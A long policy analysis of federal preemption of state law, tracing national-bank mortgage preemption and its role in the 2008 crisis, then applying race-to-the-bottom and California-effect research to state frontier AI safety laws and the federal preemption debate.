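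A second dispute was about who could inspect and sue the banks. Wachovia, a national bank, owned a North Carolina-chartered mortgage company. Michigan required mortgage companies to register with the state and submit to its inspections. In *Watters v. Wachovia* (2007), the Supreme Court held 5–3 that the subsidiary, like the bank itself, was exempt from these requirements. The decision came two weeks after New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, filed for bankruptcy.

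The states won the next case, but the ruling came after the crash. New York's attorney general had asked several national banks for data to see whether they were charging minority borrowers higher rates. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), the Court held 5–4 that the OCC could not stop a state from suing a national bank to enforce a valid state law. The state could not demand a bank's records on its own authority, as a supervisor would, and had to go to court like any other litigant.

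### Did preemption lead to more defaults?

The 2004 rule exempted national banks, but not independent mortgage companies, from state mortgage laws. Ding and colleagues used this difference to estimate the rule's effect in their 2010 report, which preceded a 2012 journal article.

They started with 2.5 million subprime and other nonprime loans made between 2002 and 2006 and sold to investors as securities. Limiting the sample to conventional 30-year first mortgages from national banks and independent companies, and dropping states that had passed their laws after the rule, left about 1.1 million loans. They counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008, as 23% did. They controlled for credit scores, debt relative to the home's value, local house prices and unemployment.

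The calculation compares odds, meaning the chance of default divided by the chance of no default. Among national banks' fixed-rate refinance loans made before the rule, the odds of default in states with a strong law were 0.653 times the odds elsewhere. For loans made in 2005 and 2006, the ratio was 0.786. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives 1.204, so the ratio rose by about 20%.

Part of that increase could have come from changes in the housing market in those states. To remove that part, the researchers made the same calculation for independent companies in states with strong laws, using the same baseline. Their ratio rose only from 1.001 to 1.003, a factor of 1.002. Dividing 1.204 by 1.002 gives an estimated effect of 1.201, meaning the rule raised the odds of default by about 20%. About 8.7% of these national bank loans defaulted, and the estimate implies that roughly 7.4% would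 have done so without the rule.

The results for other loans are much less clear.

| Type of loan | Share of sample | Estimated effect on the odds of default, 2004 loans | 2005–2006 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinance, fixed rate | 17% | +20% | +20% |
| Refinance, adjustable rate | 31% | +1% | 0% |
| Purchase, fixed rate | 13% | +2% | −10% |
| Purchase, adjustable rate | 38% | −23% | −31% |

The evidence that preemption made loans worse seems clear in only one category, which had about a sixth of the loans. In the largest category, national banks did considerably better than independent companies after the rule. The report explains that state laws placed fewer limits on purchase loans, so preemption had less to remove. That would explain an effect near zero, but not a fall of 31%. The report gives no margin of error for these estimates.

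The evidence on loan terms fits the theory better. Before the rule, 11% of national banks' fixed-rate refinance loans in states with strong laws had at least one risky feature, such as a prepayment penalty or a balloon payment. The share rose to 25% in 2004 and 29% in 2005 and 2006. It also rose in other states and among independent companies, but the relative increase was greater for national banks in states where the rule had exempted them from a strong law.

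The sample also leaves out loans that banks kept on their own books and loans that were paid off or foreclosed on before December 2006. The strong laws in Illinois, New Mexico and South Carolina took effect only six weeks before the OCC rule, so the "before" group includes no loans from those states. A program for state attorneys general at Columbia Law School funded the study, according to Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules. Attorneys general had an interest in the outcome, though this does not mean the estimates are wrong.

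A companion study found that a typical state lending law cut neighborhood default rates by as much as 18%, according to Columbia Law School's *National Banks Made Riskier Loans That Worsened Foreclosure Crisis, Study Shows*. If so, preemption removed a protection that had some value.

### How did competing lenders respond?

*Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, a 2015 draft by the economists Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, examines the same rule with a larger sample and reaches a stronger conclusion about loan terms. It covers about 7 million first mortgages made between January 2002 and December 2005, again all sold to investors. About 3.6 million were in states with strong laws.

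The draft's main comparison is between national banks and other lenders in the same county and month, before and after the rule. This removes the effect of local changes, such as rising house prices, that affected all lenders alike. After the rule, the share of national banks' loans with a prepayment penalty rose by about 15 percentage points relative to other lenders, a large change given the sample average of about 32%. The penalties also lasted four months longer, and loans with terms that state law would have forbidden became about 10 percentage points more common.

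National banks also began lending to riskier customers. Their borrowers' credit scores fell by about 41 points relative to those of other lenders' borrowers. When the economists added states without strong laws as a second comparison, the estimated drop shrank to about 10 points. The estimated increase in prepayment penalties also shrank but remained statistically significant. The direction of these results is fairly certain, but their size depends heavily on the comparison.

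The economists then looked at lenders still subject to state law. Where national banks had a larger share of the market, these lenders made more loans with adjustable rates, interest-only payments or payments that put off repaying the debt. State laws mostly did not restrict those features. The lenders did not change their use of prepayment penalties, which the laws did restrict. Their complex loans from this period were also about 5 percentage points more likely to default.

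New Century had warned investors in its annual report for 2004, which Di Maggio and colleagues quote, that competitors exempt from state laws might "capture market share from us". A state law therefore seems to have lost some of its force even over the lenders that still had to obey it, because those lenders found other ways to compete for the same customers.

This is a problem for the earlier study, which used independent companies to estimate what would have happened without preemption. If those companies also made riskier loans because of the rule, the study underestimates the rule's effect. That might also explain the odd result for adjustable-rate purchase loans, since adjustable rates were one of the features that competitors used more. But independent companies may have expanded in the most overheated markets for reasons unrelated to the OCC.

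The published version, *Partial deregulation and competition* (2019), emphasizes a comparison between national banks in states with and without strong laws. This comparison doesn't assume that local competitors were unaffected. The paper still finds a significant increase in prepayment penalties, and it also finds that competitors used low introductory rates to attract borrowers to their riskier loans.

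Neither version could measure a loan's fees or the size of its prepayment penalty. National banks' shares also did not vary randomly across counties. They were larger in less populated ones, for example. The economists got similar results when they matched comparable counties, but counties can differ in ways that the data do not record.

### How much of the crisis can preemption explain?

John Dugan, who headed the OCC from 2005 to 2010, replied to critics that national banks had made only a small share of subprime loans, and that state-supervised lenders had made many of the worst ones. This is a strong argument against the claim that preemption caused the crisis, because states had full authority over independent mortgage companies and about half the states had no strong lending law.

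In states with stricter laws, national banks' share of subprime lending rose from 9% in 2004 to 20% in 2007, according to the Center for Responsible Lending's *Allowing national banks to ignore state lending laws encouraged risky lending*. The center is an advocacy group, but its figures come from federal lending data. But the subprime market was collapsing by 2007, so the 20% was a larger share of a much smaller total.

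Ding and colleagues report that all federally exempt lenders made 46% of high-cost loans in those states in 2007, up from 16% in 2004. This figure includes federal savings institutions, which another agency had exempted from state law in 1996. Some of the growth came from national banks buying independent mortgage companies, which could free those companies from state law without changing their staff or customers.

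Risky lending also increased in states that had no strong mortgage laws to preempt. In those states, the share of national banks' adjustable-rate refinance loans with at least one risky feature rose from 74% before the preemption rule to 89% in 2005 and 2006. Preemption of mortgage laws can't explain that increase. Rising house prices and investors' demand for mortgage securities affected the whole country.

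Di Maggio and colleagues estimated in their draft that the rule's direct effect on national banks explained about 10% of the increase in predatory features such as prepayment penalties. Competitors' responses would add to this, but the draft doesn't give a total. In a related paper, *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2015), Di Maggio and Kermani used the rule to study whether extra credit contributed to a boom and bust in local house prices and business activity. If it did, the bust would also have hurt people who never took out a risky loan.

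The 2004 rule probably made lending worse in the states that had tried hardest to restrain it, and some borrowers lost their homes as a result. On this evidence, the rule was a fairly small contributing cause of the crisis. Neither study can show what would have happened if every state had passed a strong law, or if the OCC had combined preemption with equally strict rules of its own.

*A Defense of the Doctrine of Preemption*, an article in a consumer finance law journal, argues that the cost of making national banks follow fifty different sets of state laws would far exceed any benefits. The mortgage studies do not settle this, because they did not measure compliance costs or count the borrowers whom strict laws would have left without a loan.

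### What Congress changed in 2010

Congress responded to the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which restricted prepayment penalties nationwide and required nearly all mortgage lenders to check whether borrowers could repay. These protections resembled those in the strong state laws, but they also covered borrowers in states that had never passed such a law.

The act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and made its consumer protections a floor. If a majority of the states pass resolutions asking for a new consumer protection rule, the bureau must formally propose one, though the states can't dictate the final rule.

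Dodd-Frank kept preemption for national banks, but it returned to the test in *Barnett Bank* and ruled out the idea that federal banking law occupies the whole field. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents consumers' interests, says in *Supreme Court reinvigorates state laws' applicability to banks* that Congress was reacting to courts and regulators that had read federal law too broadly.

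The act also made it harder for the OCC to repeat what it had done in 2004. The agency must now decide case by case whether federal law preempts a state consumer finance law, based on that law's effect, and must consult the consumer bureau before applying its conclusion to similar laws in other states. It needs substantial evidence that the law meets the *Barnett Bank* test, and it must review each decision at least every five years. Courts weigh how thorough and consistent the agency's reasoning is instead of simply deferring to it.

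Congress also overturned the result in *Watters*, so state law now applies to a national bank's subsidiaries as it does to any other company. It confirmed that state attorneys general may sue national banks, as *Cuomo* had held, and let them enforce the consumer bureau's rules. But it left *Marquette* in place, so a bank in South Dakota can still charge customers in any state the interest rates South Dakota allows.

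The OCC gave up less than Congress seemed to expect. In 2011, it removed the words "obstruct, impair, or condition" from its rules but kept most of its list of state laws it considered preempted, including rules on escrow accounts. It argued that the list already satisfied *Barnett Bank*. The Treasury Department, of which the OCC is a part, objected that the agency was not following the new standard.

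### The fight over escrow interest

Many mortgage borrowers pay money each month into an escrow account, which the bank uses to pay their property taxes and insurance. New York requires lenders to pay at least 2% interest on these accounts. New York, California and at least 10 other states have such laws, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Appeals court rules New York interest-on-escrow law preempted by federal law* (2026). Bank of America refused to pay the interest New York required, and its customers sued.

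The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled for the bank in 2022. It held that a state could not control how a national bank used its power to hold escrow accounts, even if the burden was small. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach because Dodd-Frank requires courts to ask whether the interference is significant. It told courts to make a practical assessment by comparing the state law with those in earlier cases. These included a New York law barring national banks from using the word "savings" in advertisements, which the Court struck down in 1954, and a Kentucky law requiring banks to hand over abandoned deposits, which it upheld in 1944.

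The Court did not say which of these the escrow law resembled, and the appeals courts have since disagreed. The First Circuit rejected a national bank's challenge to Rhode Island's law, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in April 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Citizens Bank v. Conti* (2026). In October 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld California's law in a case against Flagstar Bank. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which has filed briefs for the industry, notes that the Ninth Circuit relied on its own ruling from before *Cantero* instead of making the new comparison.

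The Second Circuit made the comparison and ruled for Bank of America again on May 5, 2026. Writing for the majority, Judge Park considered both the nature and the degree of the interference. On its nature, he stressed that New York's law was not generally applicable. If that counts heavily, *Barnett Bank* protects state contract law much better than it protects laws written for mortgage lenders, which states pass in response to particular abuses.

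Dodd-Frank requires lenders to pay interest on the escrow accounts that certain mortgages must have, if state or federal law prescribes it. Borrowers argue that Congress would have had little reason to mention state law if national banks could always ignore it. The banks answer that the provision refers only to "applicable" law, and that a preempted law does not apply.

Federal regulators have moved toward the banks' side. In May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew a broad 2022 interpretation of states' enforcement powers. The OCC proposed two measures on escrow accounts that December and published the final versions on May 19, 2026, two weeks after the Second Circuit's decision. In the first, the OCC states that national banks have the power to decide whether to pay interest on escrow accounts. In the second, it concludes that federal law preempts state laws requiring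 that interest. If courts accept the first measure, a state law that requires interest would take away a choice that federal law gives banks, making it more like the Florida insurance law in *Barnett Bank*. The law firm Winthrop, in *Second Circuit again holds state escrow interest law preempted*, describes the rulemaking as designed to strengthen the banks' preemption defenses.

Sixteen years after Dodd-Frank, the appeals courts still disagree about whether a national bank must pay 2% interest on the money it holds in escrow for a homeowner's taxes. Ten states sued the OCC in August (Finkelstein, 2026, *States sue OCC over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption*). Flagstar had already asked the Supreme Court to review its loss in California. In October, the Court asked the Trump administration for its views before deciding whether to take up the issue (Law360, *Justices Seek Trump Admin's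 Views In Escrow-Interest Fight*).

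## Do states competing for business weaken safety rules or strengthen them?

South Dakota and Delaware attracted credit card issuers by lifting their limits on interest, while more than a dozen states chose to copy California's stricter rules for cars. One reason interest rules loosened while car rules tightened is that a bank could charge customers in any state under its home state's interest rules, but a carmaker has to follow the rules of the state where it sells the car.

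### Two versions of one game

A race to the bottom occurs when states weaken their rules to win business from each other or to avoid losing it. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose a strict or a lax safety rule for the companies based there. Each state starts with 2 points. A strict rule adds 1 point because it protects the state's residents. If only one state is lax, some companies move there, so that state gains 2 points from jobs and taxes and the other state loses 2. In the table, A's score comes first.

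| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is lax | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B is strict, state A scores 3 by being strict and 4 by being lax. If B is lax, A scores 1 by being strict and 2 by being lax. A does better by being lax whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore end up with 2 points when they could have had 3. No company moves, so both states give up the protection without gaining any business. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a federal floor solves it by removing the option of being lax.

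Now suppose each state's rule binds every company that sells there, wherever the company is based. A company can no longer escape State A's rule by moving to State B, so neither state can gain or lose business through its choice of rule.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| A is lax | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |

Each state now does better by being strict, whatever the other does. If companies find it cheaper to follow A's rule everywhere, B's residents get the same protection and B scores 3 without passing a law of its own.

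The second table leaves out what the rule costs the companies. If they are based in another state, workers and shareholders there bear much of that cost, so the state that wrote the rule has little reason to consider it. *Environmental Federalism*, a survey of the research (Millimet 2013), describes this as importing a cleaner environment. In the 1960s, several states without much car manufacturing began to regulate exhaust, and carmakers supported a federal law in 1965 partly to prevent state regulation. States can therefore make rules based on sales too strict. New York and Illinois have this incentive with frontier AI because most of the companies they regulate are based elsewhere.

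### Can competition between states be a good thing?

In 1992, the law professor Richard Revesz argued that competition for industry should generally serve the states' residents well. His reply to critics, *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (1997), summarizes his argument that a state setting environmental standards is in effect selling companies the right to locate there. Competition among sellers is usually good for society, and Revesz saw no reason why this market should be different.

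He supported the analogy with a model that the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab published in 1988. In the model, many states compete for investment, and each is too small to affect the return investors can get elsewhere. Each state chooses a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. More investment raises wages, but to attract it the state must accept lower tax revenue or dirtier air. Competition pushes the tax down to the cost of the services businesses use, such as police and fire protection. Each state then tightens its pollution limit until slightly cleaner air would be worth no more to residents than the wages they would lose. In the model, this outcome is the best possible for the whole country, so a federal floor could not improve on it.

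In the model, competition can also lead states to set the wrong pollution limits. A state that collects more in taxes from a factory than it spends on serving it will accept too much pollution to attract it, while a state that subsidizes factories will set limits that are too strict. Revesz thought the evidence was mixed on which is more common. By the same logic, California has a reason to regulate AI developers leniently, since their highly paid staff pay state income tax.

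Revesz accepted that states sometimes act strategically, as in the first table. But he argued that this could make rules too strict as easily as too lax, because a state with market power can impose excessive standards on companies, just as a company with market power can extract weak ones from a state. A ceiling would be the remedy for excessive standards. He also doubted that a floor would end a race to the bottom where one existed, because states that could no longer compete on pollution would compete on something else, such as taxes or worker safety.

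Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, replied that the model assumes away the main problems. It assumes that officials can measure the costs and benefits of every rule, although clean air has no market price. It assumes that they carry out their residents' wishes, although companies often have more influence than residents do. It also assumes that all pollution stays in the state that allowed it.

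Revesz answered the argument about influence well by noting that companies lobby Congress too. If a few large companies can outweigh millions of residents in a state capital, they may be able to do the same in Washington. He agreed that pollution that crosses state lines justifies federal regulation.

That concession matters a great deal for catastrophic risk, because if California weakened its rules to keep a developer, it would keep the jobs, but people in every state would share the danger from a stolen or uncontrolled model. A simulation of the electricity industry by Banzhaf and Chupp, which Millimet describes, suggests how much welfare can be lost when states ignore the harm they do to each other. They compared two policies with an ideal one in which each state fully counted the harm its pollution did elsewhere. A single national policy reduced social welfare by only 0.2%, even though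 it ignored the states' differing needs. Letting each state pursue its own interest reduced it by 31.5%.

A federal rule can also worsen the harm one state causes in another if it measures the wrong thing. The Clean Air Act limited how much pollution the air in each area could contain, so states had a reason to encourage tall smokestacks that carried pollution elsewhere. According to Revesz, the country had two smokestacks over 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

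Lawyers have had a similar argument about Delaware's corporate charters since the 1970s. A company can choose the state whose law governs relations between its managers and shareholders, wherever it does business, and many large companies choose Delaware. William Cary argued in 1974 that states competed for this business by favoring managers over shareholders, and he called for a federal minimum. Ralph Winter replied that a company with bad rules would see its share price fall, so competition should produce rules that investors like. As Swire points out, they agreed that competition made the rules laxer and disagreed only about whether this was good.

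### What happened when states regulated pollution

Economists have tested for a race to the bottom mostly by studying pollution rules. A factory usually follows the rules of the state it operates in, so it can escape strict rules by moving. If states weaken their rules to compete for business anywhere, they should do so here.

#### Do strict rules drive companies away?

Studies before the late 1990s generally found that environmental rules had little effect on where companies built factories. Later studies with better methods found larger effects. Many relied on the Clean Air Act, under which counties that fail a federal air standard face stricter regulation. Becker and Henderson studied four polluting industries between 1963 and 1992, and estimated that failing the standard reduced the number of new plants in a county by 26% to 45%. Greenstone estimated that between 1972 and 1987, the counties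 that failed lost about 600,000 jobs relative to the others.

Millimet, who worked on several of the studies in his survey, cautions that these effects are typical only of the most polluting industries. In most other industries, environmental rules are a small part of total costs, and companies choose locations for other reasons. Frontier developers are more like companies in these other industries, because writing a framework and filing reports costs very little compared with training a model.

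States may still weaken their rules if officials believe companies will leave. Konisky surveyed senior managers at state environmental agencies in 2005, and about a third replied. Of those, more than 60% said other states' actions influenced what their own state did. Almost 60% said concern about the effect on industry had been fairly or very important in discouraging a stricter standard. More than a quarter said it had been that important in decisions to allow more pollution.

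#### Did written standards fall?

President Reagan handed many environmental responsibilities back to the states in the early 1980s, which gave researchers something like an experiment. In *Regulatory Federalism and Environmental Protection in the United States*, List and Gerking (2000) tested whether emissions of sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, or manufacturers' spending on pollution control, changed afterwards, allowing for other influences such as rising incomes. Spending rose in some industries and fell in others, and emissions did not get worse. List and Gerking concluded that no race to the bottom had occurred.

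Their result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the main federal air standards remained in force as a floor that limited how far states could relax their rules. The economist Arik Levinson also objected that falling emissions do not rule out a race to the bottom, since they might have fallen further without competition between states.

Potoski (2001) used a 1998 survey of state air programs, to which 38 states replied, to examine whether states went beyond the federal floor. Eleven had a stricter limit than the federal government on at least one of the six main air pollutants, and eight had stricter standards for new sources of pollution. He found that states strengthened their programs in response to citizens' demands and did not weaken them under economic pressure. But 27 states had not gone beyond any of the federal pollutant limits. According to Millimet, Wallace Oates thought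 this was because those limits were already extremely strict.

Many states have also passed laws that stop their own agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than federal law requires. These laws turn the federal floor into a ceiling within the state. In *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, Woods (2021) studied when states adopted these laws and how much they covered, and found that competition helped spread them. States responded to the policies of their immediate neighbors and to the costs businesses faced in states with similar economies. This is the clearest evidence here that competition can limit how strict the written rules themselves are, even above a federal floor.

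#### Did enforcement fall?

A state can also compete without changing its written rules, by inspecting less often or overlooking violations. Residents are less likely to notice this than a vote to weaken a standard, and a federal floor can't easily prevent it.

Researchers test for a race to the bottom by checking whether states relax their rules when their neighbors' rules are laxer but don't tighten them when their neighbors' rules are stricter. Studies disagree about whether states behave this way.

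| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) | companies' spending on pollution control in 48 states, 1977–1994 | states responded to their neighbors only if they were laxer to begin with |
| Woods (2006) | violations and shutdown orders per surface mine in 23 states, 1987–1999 | states responded only to laxer neighbors |
| Konisky (2007) | inspections and penalties under federal air, water and waste laws, 1985–2000 | states responded to their neighbors, but not in the one-sided way a race predicts |
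| Konisky and Woods | enforcement of surface mining and air pollution rules over 35 years | states responded in the way a race predicts |

Fredriksson and Millimet measured each state's strictness by companies' spending on pollution control, adjusted for the state's mix of industries so that a state with many steel mills would not look strict merely because steelmaking is dirty. They found that lax states caught up with stricter neighbors, while strict states did not fall back toward laxer ones. This suggests a race to the top, but spending depends on both what the rules require and how firmly a state enforces them, and the study can't separate the two.

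Woods looked only at enforcement and found the opposite. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, found something in between. According to Millimet, a state increased its own enforcement by 5% to 15% when competing states increased theirs by 10%. This kind of influence can raise enforcement across the country as easily as lower it.

*The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, by Konisky and Woods, is the newest of these studies and covers a much longer period. It reports robust evidence of the one-sided pattern in both mining and air pollution. In mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents, perhaps because federal officials then put less pressure on the states. Konisky's earlier study had cast doubt on a race, which makes the new finding somewhat more convincing.

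None of this proves that fear of losing business is the cause. States may also copy each other because voters compare their own officials with those next door. But together, the studies give more reason to worry about enforcement than about written standards. For frontier AI, the same written duty to follow a safety framework could affect developers very differently in two states if only one state's attorney general ever checked compliance. California's law does not require its Attorney General to report on enforcement, so a decline in enforcement there would be hard to detect.

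### How a strict rule can spread

A large state's strict rule can spread when firms or other states adopt it. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect, the opposite of a race to the bottom. Swire describes three ways Vogel thought it could happen. Companies that already meet the strict rule to sell in California lose little if their own state adopts it, so they stop opposing it. Companies based in California may support strict rules because they can comply more easily than their competitors. Other states can also see from California's experience that companies can meet the rule at a reasonable cost.

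Vogel's main example was car emissions, which California still regulates under a federal waiver. Swire argued that few other environmental rules would spread this way. California can bar a dirty car from its market, but it has much less power over a Nevada factory's emissions, even if the factory sells to Californians. Rules are also less likely to spread when customers can easily buy the product in another state.

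In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) tested whether other states followed California in their overall spending on pollution control between 1977 and 1994. They found that California had at most a minor influence, and its immediate neighbors did not appear to follow it. California's influence on car standards therefore seems to depend on features of the car market and on the waiver, and does not extend to everything the state regulates.

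Gasoline shows what can happen when companies do not adopt one strict rule everywhere. The Clean Air Act lets states require cleaner fuel, and refiners responded by making different blends for different places, eventually more than 45. Millimet cites an estimate that requiring a clean fuel throughout a state raises wholesale prices by 16%. Switching from the neighboring states' fuel to a blend that none of them uses splits up the market and raises prices by at least 14%, so in this case the difference between states cost almost as much as the stricter standard.

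### Would a strict AI rule spread?

The law professor Anu Bradford extended Vogel's idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). *Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014) sets out five conditions under which one government's rule can spread through the market alone. The government must have a large market, the capacity to regulate and the willingness to adopt strict rules. The target of the rule must be unable to escape it by moving, and companies must find it impossible or too expensive to behave differently in different places. Bradford calls the effect de facto when companies choose to follow the rule elsewhere, and de jure when other governments write it into their own laws.

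#### Market size

About one American in nine lives in California, and about one in five lives in California, New York or Illinois, which is more customers than a large developer could easily give up. California also has leverage over AI companies that it never had over Detroit's carmakers, because many of the leading developers have their headquarters and staff there.

A small state would have much less influence. If Vermont alone adopted an expensive safety test, a developer might decide customers there were not worth the cost.

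#### Regulatory capacity

Bradford's theory requires a government that can write workable rules and punish companies that break them. California's air regulators built their expertise over decades, while the state has been receiving AI incident reports for less than a year and still has to build its capacity to evaluate models. Its AI fines are also small compared with a large developer's revenue.

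The lack of expertise in government matters much more if officials have to judge whether a model is safe than if they only have to check that a company has published a framework, which anyone can see. Illinois's audit will partly make up for it by making developers pay for outside experts, but those experts will check only whether the developers kept their promises.

#### Willingness to adopt strict rules

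California's governor vetoed the state's first frontier bill, and New York weakened its own before it took effect. Their laws mostly require what the leading developers were already doing, so companies had little to change in other states. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor's working group wrote before SB 53 passed, predicted that California's choices would influence global standards. It also stressed the economic value of an environment that encourages companies to adopt frontier AI, and that value might make a state hesitate to regulate.

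After California acted, New York and Illinois adopted somewhat stricter versions of its law. This is a de jure California effect, though three states are too few to establish a trend. California is now preparing mandatory safety standards, which would be a much better test because developers could not meet them just by publishing their existing policies.

#### Whether developers can escape

Bradford distinguishes consumers, who mostly stay where they are, from capital, which can move. A frontier developer has customers as well as offices and data centers that it could build elsewhere, so the effect of state competition depends on whether a law applies because of the customers or because of the facilities. Some of California's other AI laws clearly apply based on where users are. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) cites SB 942, which covers certain AI systems that are publicly accessible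 in California and have more than a million monthly users, wherever the company is based.

The frontier laws define a developer by what it has trained, not by where its headquarters are, so a company that moved from San Francisco to Austin would still be subject to SB 53 as long as it kept doing business in California. This makes the situation much more like the second version of the game than the first. If a state regulated only the models trained within its borders, developers could avoid the rule by training in another state, and a race to the bottom would again be a serious danger.

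A company's remaining option is to withdraw from the state's market. That would be very expensive for a company with millions of customers there, but less so for a new developer with few customers or one that only uses its models internally. A foreign developer with no staff or assets in the United States that publishes its model's weights online might ignore state law altogether. A federal rule would be about as hard to enforce against it.

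#### Whether a developer can make state versions

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied Bradford's conditions to the European Union's AI Act while it was still a proposal. They argued that whether a company offers the compliant version everywhere depends partly on how early in development it would have to create a separate one. If it must change something fundamental near the start, it may have to maintain two sets of technology in parallel, which gives it a strong reason to offer the compliant version everywhere. They thought this could apply to general-purpose models, whose developers might want any product built on them to meet European rules by default.

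For frontier models, the answer varies with the duty.

| Duty | Could a developer limit it to one state? |
|---|---|
| Train the model in a safer way | not without training a second model |
| Protect the weights from theft | hardly, since the same weights serve customers in every state |
| Test a model for dangerous capabilities | no, since the results hold everywhere |
| Publish a safety framework | no, since anyone can read it online |
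| Report an incident to state officials | yes |
| Filter a model's answers | yes, by the user's location |
| Hold back a model that fails a test | yes if customers use it through the developer's servers, but not if the developer publishes the weights |

The duties at the top of the table concern the model itself or the company's general practices, so one strict state could effectively set them for the whole country. Companies can more easily confine the last three duties to the jurisdiction that imposes them. For example, when OpenAI told the European Commission about incidents that SB 53 did not cover, European law gave California officials no right to the same information.

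A ban on releasing a dangerous model is the most important of these cases. If California barred a model that another state allowed, the developer could block Californian users and sell it everywhere else. Californians would still be exposed if someone in the other state used the model to prepare a cyberattack or a biological weapon. California would give up some benefits without getting full protection, so the second version of the game would no longer describe its position. Few developers might go to this trouble for a single state, but the option makes a release ban less likely to spread than a duty to secure weights.

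### Have developers left, or have states courted them?

Developers have threatened to leave over strict rules. In August 2024, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener answered that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. He was right that, under its terms, a company couldn't avoid the bill by moving, but the warning may still have worried officials who wanted to keep the jobs.

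Companies have responded similarly to European rules. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Meta went further in July 2024, saying it would not offer its new multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the European Union. Meta was mainly concerned about data protection law, not safety rules, but its decision shows that a developer will sometimes withhold a model even from a market larger than California's.

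Some states have offered companies lighter rules. Utah's 2024 AI law created a program that lets the state temporarily relax rules for companies testing AI products, according to *Global AI Governance Overview*. Colorado repealed its law on algorithmic discrimination, which industry representatives had sought to weaken or repeal, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026). Fear of losing business may have contributed to the repeal, but so may compliance costs and xAI's lawsuit.

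Utah's program and Colorado's law both mainly concern how businesses use AI within the state. A hospital or employer that finds the rules too burdensome can choose not to use an AI product there, and the state loses any benefit the product would have brought. States therefore have more reason to compete over these rules than over how a developer secures its model weights, since a developer can't avoid California's frontier law by opening an office in Utah.

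## Which arguments for a ceiling or a floor hold for frontier models?

By late 2026, most groups lobbying Congress about frontier AI wanted a federal law of some kind. They disagreed about how much it should require of developers and whether states could require more.

### Who wants what

President Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to the Washington Legal Foundation. His administration's March 2026 framework asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to suspend certain state AI laws while it works out a national framework. More than 40 industry and free-market groups signed the January letter, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies.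 The groups said the suspension would not leave AI unregulated, because existing laws and agencies would still apply. But federal law had no general rules on frontier safety, so if the suspension had covered state frontier laws, it would have amounted to a moratorium.

The AI companies' positions are harder to classify as favoring a floor or a ceiling. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were pressing for national standards. OpenAI has since supported Illinois's SB 315 and asked California to strengthen SB 53. Anthropic also supported SB 315, and it has proposed transparency rules that legislators could adopt at the state, federal or international level. The Washington Legal Foundation quotes Anthropic as arguing for a narrow reading of preemption, "with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority".

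State attorneys general have opposed preemption in three joint letters. Forty, including Republicans from Tennessee and New Hampshire, objected to the ten-year moratorium in 2025, according to the Washington State Attorney General. In November of that year, 36 argued that broad preemption would keep states from responding quickly to new risks, according to NAAG, their national association, in *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. The third letter, from September 2026, had 26 signatories. Their requests included federal oversight of safety testing, public findings after incidents, no preemption, and the power to enforce federal rules themselves, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026).

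The falling number of signatures doesn't necessarily mean that opposition to preemption has weakened. The third letter also called for international cooperation to pace AI's advance, which some officials may have been unwilling to endorse. Officials who did not sign may still oppose preemption. The law firm Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority* counts 17 states that did not join the November letter, and notes that leading officials in several of them, including Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, had opposed preemption separately.

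On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding safety standards written by the government rather than by AI companies, mandatory independent audits, and a "strong floor" that would let states add to the federal rules. The signatories include AI safety groups such as FAR.AI, as well as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies.

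### Would a ceiling save developers money?

CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (October 2025) set out the industry's complaint about differing rules. It compared California's SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it, and warned that companies "may face a medley of compliance burdens". California's law covered risks of more than 50 casualties, while New York's set the threshold at 100. New York gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and its penalties went up to $30 million, compared with $1 million.

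Within six months, New York had cut its maximum penalty to $3 million and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. These changes removed much of the difference between the two states' laws without action by Congress. The reporting deadlines still differ, but a developer can comply with both by meeting the shorter one.

A federal ceiling would not give most developers a single set of rules, because any company that sells in Europe would still have to follow European Union rules. CSIS found that those rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current state law.

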